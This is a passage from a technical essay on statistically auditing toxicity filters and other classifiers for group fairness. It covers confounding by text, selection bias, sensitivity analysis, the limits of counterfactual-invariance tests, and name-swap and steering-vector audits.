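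The reviews, like comments that readers label, are in the causal direction, where balancing can create an association that didn't exist. Suppose two groups each receive 100 vile, 100 rude and 800 neutral comments. All comments about the first group appear in a forum whose moderators label vile and rude comments toxic, and all comments about the second appear in a forum whose moderators label only vile ones toxic. A filter that flags vile comments flags 10% of each group. After balancing, each group is 15% toxic, but vile comments make up 7.5% of the first group and 15% of the second, so the same filter now fails demographic parity. An analyst who enforced parity on the balanced data would be correcting a disparity that balancing had caused.

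### When the control comes from the text itself

Analysts usually use software to extract topic and severity from the comments. They commonly use a topic model, which describes each text as a mixture of topics; an embedding, which turns the text into a list of numbers; or a rating from a language model.

*When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (Freyaldenhoven, 2026) studies embeddings that average the vectors of a text's words. It shows that if documents are mixtures of topics and each word is drawn independently from that mixture, adjusting for the embedding is equivalent to adjusting for the topic mixture. This removes confounding by a news story that changes what people write about, but may not remove confounding by sarcasm or anything else that depends on word order. The result also applies to the average that a very long text would have. A 15-word comment gives a noisy version of that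 average, so some confounding remains. *From Text to Treatment Effects* (2024) similarly finds that models using embeddings of text-based confounders do better than models without access to the confounders, but worse than models given the exact confounders.

An embedding can also reveal the group, which leaves few comparable comments. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, study this problem for attributes that are visible in the words, such as whether a review says "loved" or "hated", and prove a limit on how many comparable texts can remain. If some classifier can tell the groups apart from the embedding with a 1% error rate, at most 10% of texts have between a 10% and a 90% chance of belonging to a given group.

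To remedy this, they mask the words that define the attribute before learning the embedding. In simulations with topic models, masking reduced the share of documents outside the 10–90% range from 99.98% to 1.7%. When they weighted documents by their estimated chance of belonging to each group, masking also reduced the bias in an effect of 0.5 from 0.09 to 0.009. Erasing every linear trace of the attribute from the representation left a bias of 0.11, the same as not adjusting, because confounders also predict the attribute and were erased with it.

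With real Amazon reviews and simulated outcomes, masking reduced the bias from 15 to 3 percentage points under weak confounding and from 23 to 10 under strong confounding. A test could therefore still show a false gap of 10 points when confounding is strong. For comments, masking suits a test by mention, where the analyst can list the groups' names, much better than a test by author, because no word list defines a dialect.

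Ratings from language models introduce a different error. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) points out that a text is a common effect of everything its author wanted to express, so a score derived from the text can act as a collider when an analyst uses it as a control. Suppose a model rates severity correctly in the dataset of reported comments, except that it marks 20% of veiled attacks on the minority as explicit because it reacts to the group's name. Among comments rated explicit, the fair filter's catch rate is then 90% for the minority and 95% for the others. Rerunning the rating model would give the same ratings and the same false gap, so agreement between runs does not rule out this error. The analyst needs a sample that people have rated without seeing the group's name.

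### False unfairness in audio models

*Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation* (Liu, August 2026) shows how much adjusting for text can change a comparison. Liu had software read 2,000 questions aloud. Female voices read 200 simple and 800 hard questions, and male voices read 800 simple and 200 hard ones. Liu drew the scores for the answers from distributions that depended only on difficulty, so gender had no effect. Without adjustment, male scores were still 12.4% higher (95% interval 10.3% to 14.4%). After adjusting for embeddings of the questions, the difference was 0.3% or less, depending on the type of embedding, and the intervals included zero.

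This was a favourable case, because simple and hard questions formed clearly separate clusters in the embeddings. The results are less clear on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded speech. In one test set, the model's error rate for men was 0.72 times its rate for women, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.79 if every utterance is treated as independent. But the 2,620 utterances came from only 40 speakers, and once Liu allowed for differences between speakers, the ratio was 0.78 with an interval of 0.60 to 1.01. The gap was therefore no longer significant, even before Liu controlled for the text. Adding embeddings as controls raised the ratio only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.82.

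Liu concludes that speaker and content differences largely drove the disparity, but the intervals could also mean that 40 speakers are too few to tell. A ratio of 0.82 still means 18% fewer errors for men. Comments are similarly grouped by author, and one prolific author can write dozens of them. An analyst without user IDs cannot make the correction that mattered most here.

Liu took the embeddings from the model under test to control for difficulty as the model represents it. That is defensible for speech, because the embedding came from the written question and contained nothing about the voice. But holding a toxicity filter's own embedding of a comment fixed would hide almost any gap, much as holding the full text fixed does.

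### Why no test works for every control

Testing is straightforward when the control variable takes only a few distinct values. The analyst can shuffle the group tags separately within the explicit comments and within the veiled comments, recompute the gap, and repeat this thousands of times to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that when the control is discrete, conditional independence can be tested without assumptions about the distribution.

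When the control variable is continuous, such as an embedding, conditional independence is untestable unless the analyst restricts the distributions under consideration, as Shah and Peters (2018) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. A test that limits false alarms to 5% for every continuous distribution detects a real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than rejecting at random.

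No two comments have exactly the same embedding, so a test has to compare comments with similar embeddings. Group and score might both depend on the tiny differences that remain. They would then look related among neighbouring comments even though they are independent given the exact embedding. Without further assumptions, no finite dataset can distinguish this from a filter that reacts to the group.

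The usual solution is to assume that nothing changes abruptly, so that comments with close embeddings are nearly comparable. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews how such smoothness assumptions help and studies tests that divide the control variable into bins and shuffle within each bin. Narrowing the bins reduces the confounding left inside them but also leaves fewer comments to shuffle.

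*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) notes that a valid and useful test is also easy to build when the analyst knows how the control predicts each of the two variables. For comments, an analyst has to estimate these relationships, and errors in the estimates can look like unfairness. T_a has the same weakness when V is an embedding, because a classifier has to estimate P(A = a | V). A significant result is evidence against the filter only to the extent that this classifier is accurate.

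### How strong would an unmeasured bias have to be?

Adjustment deals only with variables that someone recorded. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong an unrecorded bias would have to be to change the conclusion.

Suppose nobody had recorded severity in the dataset of reported comments. The analyst sees that the filter caught 96 of 120 toxic comments about the minority and 140 of 160 others, which are odds of 4 to 1 and 7 to 1. Suppose also that reporting was even-handed for the minority, but that among attacks on others, readers were k times as likely to report a comment the filter catches as one it misses. The true catch rate for the others is then

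140 / (140 + 20k)

This equals 80% when k = 1.75, the ratio of 7 to 4. Any stronger selection would reverse the finding. The analyst can ask whether a factor of 1.75 is plausible. Readers don't see the filter's output, so the factor has to come from some trait that affects both reporting and detection. That trait must change the reporting rate by at least the same factor. In the example, readers reported explicit attacks three times as often as veiled ones, which produces a factor of exactly 1.75.

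*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) automates a more general version. The analyst draws a graph of the bias and sets a limit on its size. For selection bias, the size is the share of the population missing from the data. An optimiser then finds the lowest and highest values the fairness metric could have across all causal models that fit the graph, the data and the limit. The only variables the method needs are the group, the label and the prediction.

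They applied it to 14 standard fairness datasets and three types of classifier trained to satisfy fairness metrics. They judged 85% of the datasets to have selection bias. Even small biases often made the original result uninformative. On the Adult census data, with up to 5% of labels wrong and up to 5% of the population missing, the upper bound on the gap for a classifier trained for equalized odds reached the largest possible value.

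A small missing share can do this because it may all belong to one rare category. Suppose an archive holds 9,500 of a site's 10,000 comments, including 2,000 about a minority. The filter flags 340 of those 2,000, including 160 of the 200 that are toxic. If the 500 missing comments were all toxic attacks on the minority, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 23% to 94%. The flag rate for comments about the minority could only range from 14% to 34%, because it is calculated over 2,500 comments rather than the 700 toxic ones. This fits Fawkes and colleagues' finding that demographic parity was the most robust metric. Equalized odds was less robust than either error rate alone, since they measured it by the larger of the two gaps. Metrics based on the accuracy of positive predictions were the most fragile.

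These bounds describe the worst case and are of little use for most collections of comments, which omit far more than 5% of what people wrote. The example dataset of 1,180 comments omits 88%. To get an informative range, the analyst has to add knowledge about selection. For instance, a platform can run its filter on every comment, which determines the flag rate for the missing ones. But Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions give a false sense of security. In their reanalysis of COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, removing one arrow from the graph reduced the range for the false negative rate to a single value. They recommend starting with as few assumptions as possible to see which ones affect the result.

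Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, developed tools that measure how unfair a supposedly counterfactually fair classifier becomes as unmeasured confounding grows. For data where outcomes are known only for some people, *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) splits the observed disparity into components and gives conditions under which the true disparity stays below a chosen limit.

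Such a limit is often a better benchmark than zero, because imperfect controls nearly always leave a small gap, and any gap is statistically significant in a large enough dataset. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a gap in a harmful direction exceeds a tolerance set in advance. It separates certifying a violation, which requires strong evidence, from early screening, where missing a real problem may be worse than a false alarm. In the example above, selection by a factor of 1.75 is needed to explain away the whole 7.5-point gap, but a factor of 1.24 is enough to bring it within a tolerance of 5 points, so the finding is more fragile when tested against that tolerance.

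## What passing or failing a test shows about the classifier

A gap between groups that survives adjustment and a sensitivity analysis still doesn't prove that a filter is unfair, and the absence of a gap is even weaker evidence that it is fair.

### A failed test counts against three claims

An analyst who expects no gap assumes that the filter is fair, the causal graph is right, and the adjustment set is valid. If the gap is too large to be due to chance, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the gap doesn't show which. For example, raters may judge remarks about a minority more strictly than the graph allows for. Or the graph may be right, but one in five severity tags may be wrong.

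How much a failed test counts against the filter depends on how well supported the causal graph and the adjustment set are. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the filter is equally likely to be fair or unfair. Suppose also that when the graph and the adjustment set are both right, a fair filter fails the test 5% of the time and an unfair one fails 80% of the time. If either is wrong, any filter fails 80% of the time.

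| Confidence in graph and adjustment set | Probability that a filter that failed is unfair |
|---|---|
| 100% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 20% | 55% |

Collecting more comments would hardly help. With 80% confidence in the graph and unlimited data, a failed test would raise the probability that the filter is unfair to only 83%, even if unfair filters always failed and fair ones failed only when the graph was wrong. A random sample of the site or an experiment on the raters would help more, because it would raise the analyst's confidence in the graph.

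### Equal rates can hide unequal treatment

A pass is hard to interpret even when the graph and the adjustment set are known to be correct. Fawkes and Evans show why with two binary variables, a group and an outcome. Suppose a filter lets through 30% of the comments about each of two groups, R and S, and flags the rest. There is no confounding or selection. Each comment is one of four types, depending on what the filter would do if the comment were about R and what it would do if the comment were about S. The table gives three mixes of these types, each totaling 100 comments, that all produce these rates.

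| Type of comment | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let through either way | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Flagged either way | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Flagged only if about R | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Flagged only if about S | 0 | 15 | 30 |
| Unaffected by the group | 100% | 70% | 40% |

If p is the share let through in each group and λ is the share let through either way, the unaffected share is

1 − 2p + 2λ, with λ anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p

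The data determine p but not λ. At p = 0.5, the unaffected share can be anything from 0 to 100%. Fawkes and Evans conclude that no set of independences implies counterfactual invariance or limits how often switching the group would change the outcome. They prove the same for non-constant classifiers with many inputs.

A low flag rate limits how many of a filter's decisions can depend on the group, but every flag it raises could still depend on it. A filter that flags 5% of comments in each group must treat at least 90% of comments the same regardless of group, because it lets most of them through.

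Fawkes and Evans also show that, among discrete models with the required independences, the strictly invariant ones have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost certainly not be strictly invariant. This result matters less than the missing bound, because a filter whose output depends on the group in only one comment in a million also breaks strict invariance, and developers don't pick filters at random.

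If the adjustment set is valid, a pass does establish a weaker property, because the independence is equivalent to what Fawkes and Evans call distributional counterfactual invariance. This means that among comments from one group in the same stratum, switching the group would leave the share flagged unchanged. All three mixes have this property.

Narrower strata can expose some of the cancellation. Mix 3 might come from a filter that flags remarks about terrorism only if they mention R, and remarks about abortion only if they mention S. Comparing comments within each topic would reveal this. If the strata were so narrow that each contained a single text, the weaker property would amount to strict counterfactual fairness. But the group affects the text, and independences again provide no bound once the strata depend on something that the group affects and the filter uses.

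### How likely are effects to cancel?

These results don't contradict Anthis and Veitch's statement that a classifier is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies a group metric. That statement assumes faithfulness, which rules out mixes 2 and 3 because in both the group affects individual flags but not the rates.

People usually defend faithfulness by arguing that exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. Once a filter has passed, though, exact fairness needs an explanation too. The possible mixes of the four types form a three-dimensional space. The mixes with equal rates form a surface in that space, and the mixes in which the group has no effect form a line on that surface. An analyst with no reason to expect fairness should therefore consider cancellation the more likely explanation. If the developers built the filter to ignore group names, the analyst should expect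 exact independence, and a pass is good evidence that the developers succeeded.

The faithfulness assumption is least credible for a filter that developers trained to pass the test. A training penalty on unequal error rates falls as much when effects cancel out as when the filter is fair. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) mention the objection that some effects exist precisely to balance others, for example in biological systems and policy decisions. Tuning a filter for parity is such a decision.

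Fawkes and Evans's premise also has the drawback of allowing every mix of comment types, including those in which naming a group prevents exactly as many flags as it causes. If an analyst could assume that mentioning R never makes a flag less likely, equal rates would be enough to show fairness. No comments would be "flagged only if about S", so equal rates would mean that none were "flagged only if about R" either. But this assumption is risky for toxicity filters, which might flag friendly mentions of a group too often and attacks on it too rarely.

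### When one group cannot stand in for the other

The mixes above also require that comments about R show what comments about S would have looked like if they had been about R. This is the unconditional form of the ignorability assumption mentioned earlier, written X(a) ⊥ A. Randomised trials satisfy it by assigning people to groups by chance. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic argue that selection usually makes it false in fairness data.

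The main example is a dataset of law-school applicants' college grades and admission-test scores. With sex as the attribute, ignorability would mean that the male applicants, had they been born female, would all still have finished college and taken the test, and would look just like the women who applied. In the 1950s, many of those men would probably never have gone to college had they been women. A disability that halves the time someone can study raises a similar problem. An applicant who succeeded despite the disability would probably have been exceptional without it, but under ignorability that person's counterpart without it is only an average applicant.

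The condition that a selected dataset has to meet is "ignorability under selection":

X(a) ⊥ A | S = 1 for every a

If ignorability holds in the whole population, this is equivalent to a condition on the selection rates. For every a, a′ and kind of person x found in group a,

P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

S(a′) indicates whether the person would have entered the dataset as a member of group a′. Switching the group must therefore multiply each person's chance of selection by the ratio of the groups' overall selection rates.

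Fawkes and colleagues list three ways to meet the condition. The data may cover everyone, as a census does, or selection may be random. Selection may also depend on the group and the other variables in exactly the right proportions, which would violate faithfulness.

The Adult income data fail the condition for sex. Women are about 0.475 times as likely as men to be in the dataset, but a woman who meets its fixed rules on working hours and earnings is certain to be included. To meet the condition, her chance of inclusion if she were a man would have to be 1/0.475, or about 210%, which is impossible. So no causal model in which background factors are independent and nothing else causes sex can produce the right counterfactuals from these data.

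The equation does not hold for the earlier 10,000 comments either. The collector took 15% of the comments that target the minority and 11% of the others. It took 60% of the toxic comments about the minority, so for such a comment the left side is 60/15, or 4. If the comment had targeted someone else, the collector would have taken it 20% of the time, so the right side is 20/11, or about 1.8. In the dataset, 40% of the comments that target the minority are toxic. Changing their target would leave that share at 40%, but only 18% of the dataset's comments with other targets are toxic.

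Under these assumptions, every truly counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity in the dataset if and only if ignorability holds under selection. A predictor that is counterfactually fair only under an incorrect model that assumes ignorability also satisfies parity, but its parity has no causal meaning.

Comparing comments with the same label avoids the problem in this example, because toxic comments about others are good stand-ins for toxic comments about the minority. The third way of meeting the condition is also more plausible for comments than for law schools. It holds for toxicity if the target doesn't affect toxicity, and if one stage of collection picks comments by target alone and another by toxicity alone.

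Fawkes and colleagues assume that ignorability holds in the whole population, which is plausible for sex at birth. They leave out race because it is correlated from birth with family education, income and neighbourhood. Comments are also harder than sex at birth in this respect, because the target of a comment is not random. Even a complete archive would therefore need adjustment for topic.

They also consider two ways to redefine the counterfactual. One is to compare only people who would have entered the dataset whatever their group, but nobody can identify those people. The other is to change the attribute at the moment of selection and leave everything earlier unchanged. For law-school applicants, that means changing the sex on the form and keeping the grades, much as one would change the group's name in a comment and keep the other words.

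### What counts as the same comment?

"The same comment about another group" can mean at least three things.

| Version | What changes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words | The group's name | Whether the filter reacts to the name |
| Rewritten text | The name and everything that has to fit it, such as "mosque" or "imam" | Whether the filter treats equivalent remarks about two groups alike |
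| Different author | The author's group and whatever follows from it, such as dialect and choice of topic | Whether belonging to a group affects how the filter treats what a person writes |

The versions can produce different results. "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to church" if only the group's name changes, and "Jews go to temple" if the rest of the sentence is changed to match. A different author might not have written about religion at all.

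A deeper objection is that nobody can change a person's social category while keeping everything else fixed. Jessica Hullman summarises Lily Hu's version of this objection in a 2023 blog post on causal inference in machine learning. Hu discusses a well-known experiment in which researchers sent employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races. As with the White version of Bob, the defendant mentioned earlier, it is unclear what Greg, the White counterpart of a Black student called Jamal, would be like. He could have the same grades at the same school, higher grades there, or a place at a mostly White school nearby. If race partly consists of such circumstances, a Greg who shares all of them with Jamal isn't simply Jamal with a different race.

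A commenter on Hullman's post replies that the name is the employer's only evidence of race, so changing it changes everything about race that the employer can respond to. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) make a similar point about filters in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*. Their intervention is well defined because it changes words in a text, not anyone's identity.

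This reply works for tests by mention, because a filter's only input is text and an analyst can state exactly which words changed. It works less well for tests by author. Another commenter imagines an employer who bans high-volume hairstyles for everyone. Among employees with the same hairstyle, race makes no difference, but the ban still burdens Black employees more. Here, as in the earlier example of a filter that penalises a dialect's grammar, the test clearly answers a narrower question than whether the treatment is fair to the group.

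### Scoring both versions of a comment

In a perturbation test, the analyst runs the filter on both versions of each comment and counts how often the prediction changes. Fawkes and Evans prove that an observational test cannot bound this frequency. In mix 3, the average difference in predictions between versions would be zero, but 60 of 100 predictions would change, so the analyst should report the count as well as the average.

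Selection on the label can't create a gap within a pair, because each comment is compared with an altered version of itself. Selection still affects which pairs enter the average. The main risk is that the altered text doesn't mean what the analyst intends.

Early examples from Garg and colleagues show that a swap test can expose a fault in a classifier but can also penalize a correct distinction. Their toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance, which is hard to defend. But a good filter should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals, and they focused their swap tests on harmless comments because they expected fewer of these pairs there.

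They tried several remedies, including replacing every identity word with the same placeholder and penalising score differences between swapped versions during training. The table gives average gaps on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Swap gap, harmless comments | Gap in harmless comments passed | Gap in toxic comments caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.140 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
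| Strong penalty | 0.002 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Both remedies nearly or completely eliminated the swap gap, but they widened the gap in toxic comments caught. Asymmetric pairs account for part of the loss in detection. The penalised classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original caught, and one of the researchers judged that 27 of them had an asymmetric counterpart. For identity words left out of training, the swap gap fell only from 0.091 to 0.076.

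In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) deal with asymmetry by labelling each pair in advance. For about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in race or gender, they recorded whether the response should stay the same, should differ, or could do either. They acknowledge that these labels rest on contestable value judgments. Labelling pairs this way for a toxicity test would at least make those judgments visible before anyone saw the results.

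In the same study, a common form of reinforcement learning made a small language model more helpful but widened the differences between its answers to paired prompts. One remedy did well on multiple-choice and yes/no tests but clearly less well on open-ended answers. If a platform's moderation model also explains its decisions to users, comparing only the flags could miss differences in the explanations.

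### When rewriting changes more than the dialect

Rewriting a comment in another dialect is harder than swapping a name. Several audits have used a public set of tweets in African American English that crowdworkers "translated" into Standard American English. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) argue that these pairs are unsuitable for measuring dialect bias. The instructions told workers to correct punctuation, expand acronyms and remove emoticons. Workers also removed swear words, although the instructions asked them to keep all but one. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swear words than its translation.

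This flaw would be especially serious for a toxicity filter, since a filter that ignored dialect could still give the originals higher scores because of their swearing. Harvey and colleagues suggest that other tweets from the source collection would make a better comparison, since they are likely to be similarly informal. But those tweets have different authors and topics, so the comparison would again be observational and the analyst would need an adjustment set.

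*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) still uses 2,019 of these pairs, so the same doubt applies to the size of the rating gaps it reports. Language models rated each tweet for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They rated the African American versions more negatively, and the difference grew when both versions were presented together. The pairs were the same in both formats, so the translations' flaws alone can't explain the increase. The test format should therefore match how the model will be used. A filter that scores comments one at a time should be tested with separate scoring, and a model that ranks a moderation queue should be tested with side-by-side comparison.

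### Changing the model's representation instead of the text

Some comments cannot be convincingly rewritten to be about another group. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, instead alter the list of numbers with which a model represents the text. They keep the part from which no linear formula can recover the attribute and replace the rest with values typical of the other group. The method assumes that the model stores the attribute linearly, which they call a strong assumption.

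In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) apply a related idea inside large language models. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to gender or race, remove the text's existing signal along it, and then push the activity towards either end by varying amounts. The slope of the output against the size of the push measures how much the decision depends on gender or race. None of their four tasks was toxicity detection, but the method could test a language model used as a filter.

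In one task, models judged defendants from a single utterance. The table gives the conviction rate for Black defendants minus that for white defendants, in percentage points, as measured by three tests. For steering, the figure is the slope.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | +3.2 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | +2.3 |
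| Saul-7B | +2.9 | −14.7 | +19.7 |

The two text-based tests disagree widely, and for Saul-7B their results have opposite signs. Steering gives a third result, which isn't necessarily correct. The race direction comes partly from the translated tweets that Harvey and colleagues criticise, so it may also encode profanity or informality. A second direction, from texts in which people wrote as themselves and as members of another race, also gave positive results for all four models. For Saul-7B, though, the figure fell from 19.7 to 4.6, partly because of differences in layer and scaling.

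The credit-scoring results are more convincing. Changing the stated gender altered Llama-3.1-8B's average prediction of bad credit by only 0.7 points, while steering indicated an effect of 5.1 points. Cyberey and colleagues then removed the stated gender and inserted first names. Names used almost exclusively by one sex produced a gap of 4.3 points in the same direction. So swapping the stated gender had missed a dependence that ordinary text could trigger. However, names may also suggest age or social class, and steering could push a model into states that few real texts produce.

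### When the two kinds of test should agree

The average swap effect should match the adjusted gap between groups if three conditions hold. Within each stratum of the selected data, one group's comments must be a fair substitute for the other's. The swap must change everything the attribute changes and nothing else. Both tests must give the same weight to each kind of comment. Even if the averages match, the cancellation in mix 3 is still possible.

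These conditions often fail. Chen, Ji and Evans ran both tests on classifiers that predict a person's occupation from an online biography (*Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, 2024). For nearly all of the 28 occupations, the swap gap was closer to zero than the observed gap between men and women. For a few, including DJ and pastor in one model, the two gaps had opposite signs.

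Chen and colleagues then built a simple word-counting classifier and set the weights of its gendered words to zero. This necessarily removed the swap gap, but the observed gap remained for most occupations. They interpret the remaining gap as bias from less explicit signs of gender. It could also reflect real differences between the men's and women's biographies, such as which specialities they describe, and the two tests alone can't separate these explanations.

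| Group comparison | Swap test | Possible explanations | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | No gap | Different topics or severity, selection, or cues that the swap left in place | Adjust for topic and severity, then rewrite more of the text |
| No gap | Gap | Opposite effects cancel, or the altered texts have different meanings | Count changes in each direction and ask readers to rate both versions |
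| Gap | Opposite gap | The name and the rest of the comment have opposite effects | Measure the two parts separately |
| No gap | No gap | Fair treatment, or cancellation that both averages hide | Count changed predictions and try other identity words |

An analyst can split an observed gap into two parts by swapping the group names in the collected comments and scoring them again. Suppose a filter flags 31% of comments about one group and 17% of comments about another. When the analyst replaces the first group's name with the second's, the filter flags 28% of the first set. The name accounts for 3 points of the 14-point gap, and other differences between the comments account for 11. Swapping names in the second set instead may give a different split, because a name can matter more in some contexts than in others.

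The analyst can then compare the swapped comments with the second set within each topic and level of severity. If the gap shrinks from 11 points to 1, most of it came from differences in topic and severity. If it stays near 11, the filter may be reacting to words like "mosque" that the swap left in place, or to a difference that nobody recorded.
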